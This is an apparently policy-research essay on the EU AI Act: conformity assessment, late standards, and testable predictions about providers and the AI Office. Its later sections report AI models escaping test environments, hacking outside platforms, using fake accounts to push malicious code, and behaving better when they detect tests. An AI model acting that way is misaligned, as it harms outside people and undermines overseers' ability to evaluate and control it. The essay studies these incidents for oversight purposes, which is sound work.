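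The European Union's amendment makes an exception for companies that build a biometric system on their own general-purpose AI model, though few systems are likely to qualify. For those that do, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The provider no longer chooses that body, which resembles one part of the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, but still pays it directly.

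AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's usual assessment, which now includes the Act's requirements. If the product's own law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. The amendment took machinery out of this group, and the machinery law will get its own AI requirements by August 2028. The amendment also excluded components that only assist users or improve performance, unless a failure would endanger health or safety.

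### Late standards and assessors

A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The standards will probably also settle what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the board overseeing their work then made two decisions to support the committee responsible. A year later the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. That standard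 covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it and still sell a tool that ranks people unfairly.

The missing standards were a main reason for the postponement, which Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). Duties for the uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

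It is unclear how many notified bodies EU states have designated. When the European Commission proposed the amendment, it cited delays in designating both assessors and national authorities. As a stopgap, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. On 18 November 2026, member states were still reporting on their work to appoint market surveillance authorities, which will enforce most of the rules, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

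The two delays make each other worse. If the duties began today, every provider of a new biometric system would need a notified body to assess it, because the standards that would let providers assess their own systems don't exist yet.

People also disagree about who should write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards bodies are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. It complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public can't see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. Anjinho took up these points in an April letter to the Commission (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She noted that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised an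 overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether this extends to documents about how committees write them.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An ombudsman can't force the Commission to act. Transparency alone wouldn't correct an imbalance on the committee, but it would let outsiders see who had proposed a weak threshold. Even a standard that nobody has weakened for their own benefit can miss much of the harm, as the accessibility guidelines did for blind people.

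### What scholars expect

Some scholars think the procedure could work if the EU tightens it. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-Market Monitoring* (2022), Jakob Mökander and colleagues saw the first draft of the Act as the beginnings of a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They wanted verifiable criteria and stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius were more sceptical in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do the real rule-making and criticised how much the draft relied on self-assessment. Waldman's work on privacy gives another reason for doubt. But Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews suggest that a flexible duty to manage risk could lead companies to hire people who know how to do it.

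Both outcomes will probably occur. A large provider with its own testing team may use the Act's flexibility well, while a small one without specialists may only fill in the forms. The earlier cases give some idea of how often each happens. The percentages in the five predictions below are judgement calls, and their dates should move by the same amount if the EU postpones the duties again.

### Many providers will avoid the high-risk label

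Most of the New York employers that answered researchers' questions said the hiring law did not apply to them. EU providers may make similar claims, for example that a scoring tool only "prepares" a recruiter's decision.

To test this, researchers could list the recruitment tools that first went on sale after 2 December 2027 and are advertised on their own websites as scoring or ranking applicants. They could then look for these tools in the EU database on 2 December 2028. The prediction is that fewer than half will be registered as high-risk. Researchers should count the rest separately as "registered as exempt" or "missing", because the providers of missing tools may never have heard of the law.

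The rule on profiling is the best reason to expect a different result. It depends mostly on what the software does, whereas New York's test depends on how recruiters use the software. An EU authority can often tell from a tool's advertising that it was wrongly exempted.

The Act's larger fines are a weaker reason. A provider that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €150,000, well below the maximum for a year of daily violations in New York.

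### The files will be more complete than the testing

M.D. Anderson had extensive encryption paperwork when a thief took its unencrypted laptop, and many U.S. agencies with good accessibility procedures still had lower conformance. AI providers will probably also find it easier to complete the required documents than to show that their systems treat people fairly.

Anyone can check the following prediction in the EU database. By 2 December 2028, at least 80% of the recruitment tools registered as high-risk will have both a declaration and instructions there, but fewer than a third of the instructions will give separate results for women and men. The Act requires results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a provider that leaves them out may not be breaking the law, and it may have tested the tool without publishing the results.

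Researchers could get a more direct answer by buying access to a tool and submitting each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If changing the name moved 5% of the CVs below the cutoff and 1% above it, about 300 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Studies that send fictitious applications to employers need tens of thousands of applications, but they test the whole hiring process rather than only the software.

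The strongest argument against this prediction is that software is easy to test. A provider can run thousands of CVs through its tool overnight, whereas a hospital has to find and inspect each laptop. Once a harmonised standard specifies a test, many providers may run it simply because it takes little effort.

### Providers will share the same paperwork

Copied text turned up in British accessibility statements and, according to some accountants, in SOC 2 reports. The EU is also encouraging standardized paperwork. The amendment provides a template for monitoring plans and a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, which notified bodies must accept.

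By 2 June 2029, researchers could compare the passages on risks and human oversight in the instructions for 100 randomly chosen high-risk systems from unrelated providers. The prediction is that at least 30 will share more than half of that text with another provider's instructions.

A shared template from a good supplier can spread compliance to thousands of customers who know little about the law, as Shopify's cookie banners suggest. An authority that finds the same text in many files should check the template first.

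AI systems may differ because their risks depend on each system's data and purpose, which a template can't fill in. But providers can ask a language model to reword a generic file for every product, and the text would look original even if nobody had thought about the particular system. If the overlap between files is low, researchers should also check whether the listed risks fit the product.

### Systems will improve most where authorities test them

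The British website tests and the Gujarat experiment suggest that firms improve when someone tests their actual performance and follows up. The AI Act lets authorities test systems, but they could spend their time reading documents instead.

A fair test would start with CV-screening tools that show a bias when researchers swap the names on CVs. An authority would test a randomly chosen half of the tools and tell their providers what to fix, and would ask the other providers only for their documents. The prediction is that a year later, and no later than the end of 2029, the share of tools without the bias will be at least 20 percentage points higher in the tested group. A smaller difference would refute the prediction. With about 40 tools in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% fixed and 20% fixed.

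If authorities don't use a lottery to choose which tools to test, researchers could still compare tested tools with similar untested ones, but authorities will probably pick the tools that look worst, which would bias the comparison. If no authority has tested a CV tool by then, nobody will be able to check the prediction, and the lack of testing would itself be a bad sign.

Improvements may spread further in AI than they did among public websites. Many CV tools run on the same few general-purpose models, so a supplier that fixes its model after one test could improve dozens of products. Other providers may also fix their tools because they fear being tested next. Untested tools would then improve too, so comparing them with tested tools would understate the effect of testing.

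### Few updates will lead to a new assessment

A Common Criteria certificate covers only one version of a product. The AI Act lets a provider describe future changes in its first assessment and make them later without a new assessment. This is sensible for software that changes every month, but it lets the provider decide how broadly to describe those changes.

Declarations of conformity are dated, so outsiders can compare them with providers' release notes. On 2 December 2029, researchers could check the recruitment tools that have been registered in the database as high-risk for at least a year and whose providers have announced a new model or scoring method since registration. We predict that fewer than a quarter of these tools will have a declaration dated after the change. A low figure wouldn't prove that providers had broken the law, since they may have planned the changes from the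 start.

It also wouldn't prove the tools had become worse. Providers can rerun their tests automatically with every release, which a chip maker can't do with a months-long laboratory evaluation. Providers must also keep monitoring the tool after the sale. If researchers swap names on CVs before and after an update and find no new bias, the old declaration has done little harm.

Incident reporting is less likely to catch a bad update. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, the employer sees a list of scores, and the provider often doesn't know the applicants' ethnic origin. Unless one of them looks for a pattern, there may be no incident to report.

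## General-purpose AI models: what the record predicts

The AI Act treats models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini as general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Their providers have duties under the Act, but they don't have to do a conformity assessment, declare compliance or add a CE mark. A company that sells a CV-screening tool built on one of these models will have to declare that the tool complies with the Act and add a CE mark.

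The main reason is probably that these models have no single purpose. An assessor can test a CV tool on CVs, but a language model may write poems, contracts and computer viruses, so nobody can list in advance every test it would have to pass. The Act instead sets rules for how the companies behave and makes the European Commission's AI Office their single supervisor.

### Duties in place of a CE mark

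Every provider must write technical documentation, give the firms that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duties.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra duties. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

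These duties are as vague as those for high-risk systems. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies may use the code to show that they comply. But only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models, according to the European Parliament.

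About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and said the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

### What the safety chapter asks for

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Under the safety chapter, it would take these steps:

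1. Framework: it writes down how it will assess and limit severe risks and who is responsible, and gives the document to the AI Office.
2. Risk identification: it considers at least four risks, namely help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others.
3. Evaluation: it tests whether the model could, for example, guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It normally needs independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it can't find anyone suitable.
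4. Acceptance criteria: it compares the results with limits it set in advance and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. Model report: it sends the AI Office the results and its reasons for releasing the model.
6. Incident reporting: after release, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

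The provider of a general-purpose AI model sets its own limits, as the provider of a CV tool does. But the AI Office receives the model report automatically, while a national authority has to request a CV tool's file and may never do so.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began.

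The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then be fined.

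More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, many had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none. That is a poor start for the duty outsiders can check most easily, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Evidence on the safety chapter is harder to find, because companies give their model reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full.

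Some of the requests came after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, partly because the incidents happened during testing and the Act mainly regulates models that a provider places on the EU market.

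Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. Euractiv links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, but it isn't clear whether the notification or the blog post came first. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It doesn't seem to have recalled a model or fined anyone so far.

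### An outside check on a claim of low risk

Anthropic publishes its own risk assessments, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February.

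The rating depends on a series of claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought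 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessment based on weak evidence can reach the right conclusion, but it adds little to what people already believed. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a model's risk is low, and a careful assessment would give a "low" rating to 95% of low-risk models and 5% of high-risk ones. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is low rises to 99.4%. If the assessment gave that rating to 60% of high-risk models instead of 5%, the chance would rise only to 93.4%.

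The reason METR found most convincing will also become less reliable as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Arguing that a model's capabilities are limited requires a new test for each stronger model, and fewer and fewer test tasks are difficult enough.

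METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident, but they found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The model had become too capable for the tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the August version, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

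METR's independence has limits. For the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their text, though it removed nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence.

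Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. These are real weaknesses, and METR also can't fine anyone. But METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, while the companies that certified Rahaman and colleagues' flawed online shop never said that about their customer's evidence.

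### Why a good test result may not carry over to use

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but detects nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Merchants do something similar when they fix their security in the weeks before a PCI DSS audit.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). Newer models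 behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

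Models also change quickly. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later. By then, METR (2026) had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, based on five tasks and ten business days of access. A model can also behave differently with other tools or safeguards, so a test result, like a Common Criteria certificate, applies to one setup.

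Severe harms are too rare to count. AISI could detect the problem with Mythos 5 in 43 runs because it happened in a fifth of them. If it had happened once in 1,000 runs, AISI would have had a 96% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million realistic runs without a failure. Weeks of ordinary use without a disaster can rule out common failures, but they are little evidence against one that might happen once in ten years.

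The next five predictions mostly use counts of claims, safeguards and events, because too few companies make the most advanced models for a useful comparison between companies. As with the predictions for high-risk systems, the numbers are judgement calls.

### The AI Office will read more than it tests

New York's regulator reviewed the audits that employers had published and did little else, and HHS reviewed documents when it audited hospitals. The AI Office has also started by asking for information. By 2 August 2028, the AI Office will have publicly reported tests that it ran or commissioned on fewer than five models, and it will have fined no company for a poor risk assessment.

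The AI Office has a much easier job than those regulators, which is the best reason to doubt this prediction. HHS oversees thousands of hospitals, while probably no more than a few dozen companies make models with systemic risk. The office sent its first requests within three weeks of getting its powers, and it is preparing for more technical work. It has held a workshop on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and the Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on evaluators who work inside a company. If the office tests models without announcing it, researchers could ask only how many tests it has run, and not for the results.

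### Companies will loosen limits more often than they hold models back

When a laboratory finds a problem in a security product, the maker sometimes corrects its claims about the product instead of fixing it. AI companies can similarly change their acceptance criteria instead of their models. Anthropic has updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report, though an update can make a threshold stricter or looser.

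Critics also object that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this and other changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

The prediction is that, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028, signatories will loosen the limits in their frameworks more often than they are publicly known to hold back or delay a model because it failed one of the company's criteria. To test this, researchers could collect every version of the frameworks published in that period. Two reviewers who don't know which company wrote each version would count a limit as loosened if the change lets through a model that the old limit would have stopped.

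Companies wrote their first limits before anyone knew what these models would be like, so some changes to those limits will be sensible corrections. Companies also hold models back. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's costly safety decisions. A company may withhold a failed model without telling anyone, so the AI Office should publish a yearly count of such cases without naming the companies.

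### Some declared safeguards won't cover everything

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably smaller than the figure of 133 million chats suggests. But the gap is the same as on websites whose cookie banners don't control some of their tracking scripts.

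Other companies probably have similar gaps. By 2 August 2028, company disclosures or regulators' findings will have shown that at least two signatories other than Anthropic had a safeguard against severe misuse that did not run on a whole category of traffic for 30 days or more.

AI companies can prevent such gaps more easily than hospitals can keep track of laptops. A company can send every request through the same filter and use software to raise an alarm when a request bypasses it. If no further gaps come to light, this may be the reason, but companies might also have failed to look or kept quiet. Anthropic looks worse than its competitors partly because it published the problem.

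### Checking the raw data will reveal more errors

Evaluators who can see the underlying records should find mistakes that a reader of the finished report would miss. New York State's auditors found problems the city had missed when they repeated its reviews of hiring audits and checked more closely.

Anthropic has already found a mistake of its own while preparing for an outside check. It had searched about 141,000 test records for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. While gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet examined those records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

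For a fair test, the AI Office could take 150 factual claims from finished model reports in 2028 and choose 75 at random. Evaluators would check those 75 against the companies' raw data and the rest against the report alone. The prediction is that by the end of that year, the share of claims in which they find material errors will be at least 15 percentage points higher in the group checked against raw data. With 75 claims in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 5%.

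The threat of inspection might lead companies to check every claim more carefully before they submit a report. The two groups would then look alike because the threat had worked. The result would also be misleading if the evaluators were too close to the companies to report what they found, a concern Gyges raises. Adding a few deliberate errors to the material, with the companies' agreement, would show whether the evaluators report the errors.

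### A short list could make models harder to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's monitoring or filters, and the company can't take them back. As with Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls could address several common ways in:

- keep a register of every copy of the weights;
- let only a few people and programs reach them, and require a second proof of identity;
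- encrypt the stored copies;
- limit how much data can leave the systems that hold them;
- log every access and have someone investigate unusual ones.

The limit on outgoing data is especially useful because model weights are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave, copying it out takes 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. Inspectors can also check each of these controls directly, which they can't do for a model's alignment. The Code already includes security measures of this kind, but a company can formally adopt them and still overlook a copy of the weights on a researcher's server.

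The AI Office could hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file of the same size from companies that lack some of these controls, then repeat the attempts after the companies adopt the full list. We predict that the share of attempts that succeed within two weeks will fall by at least half by the end of 2029. About 60 independent attempts before and 60 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 25%.

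The largest AI companies may already have most of these controls, so the list may mainly help smaller developers, much as compliance seemed to help only the weaker hospitals. The controls might not stop a foreign intelligence service that has bribed an employee, or an AI agent that the company has given access to the weights. They do nothing about models whose developers publish the weights.
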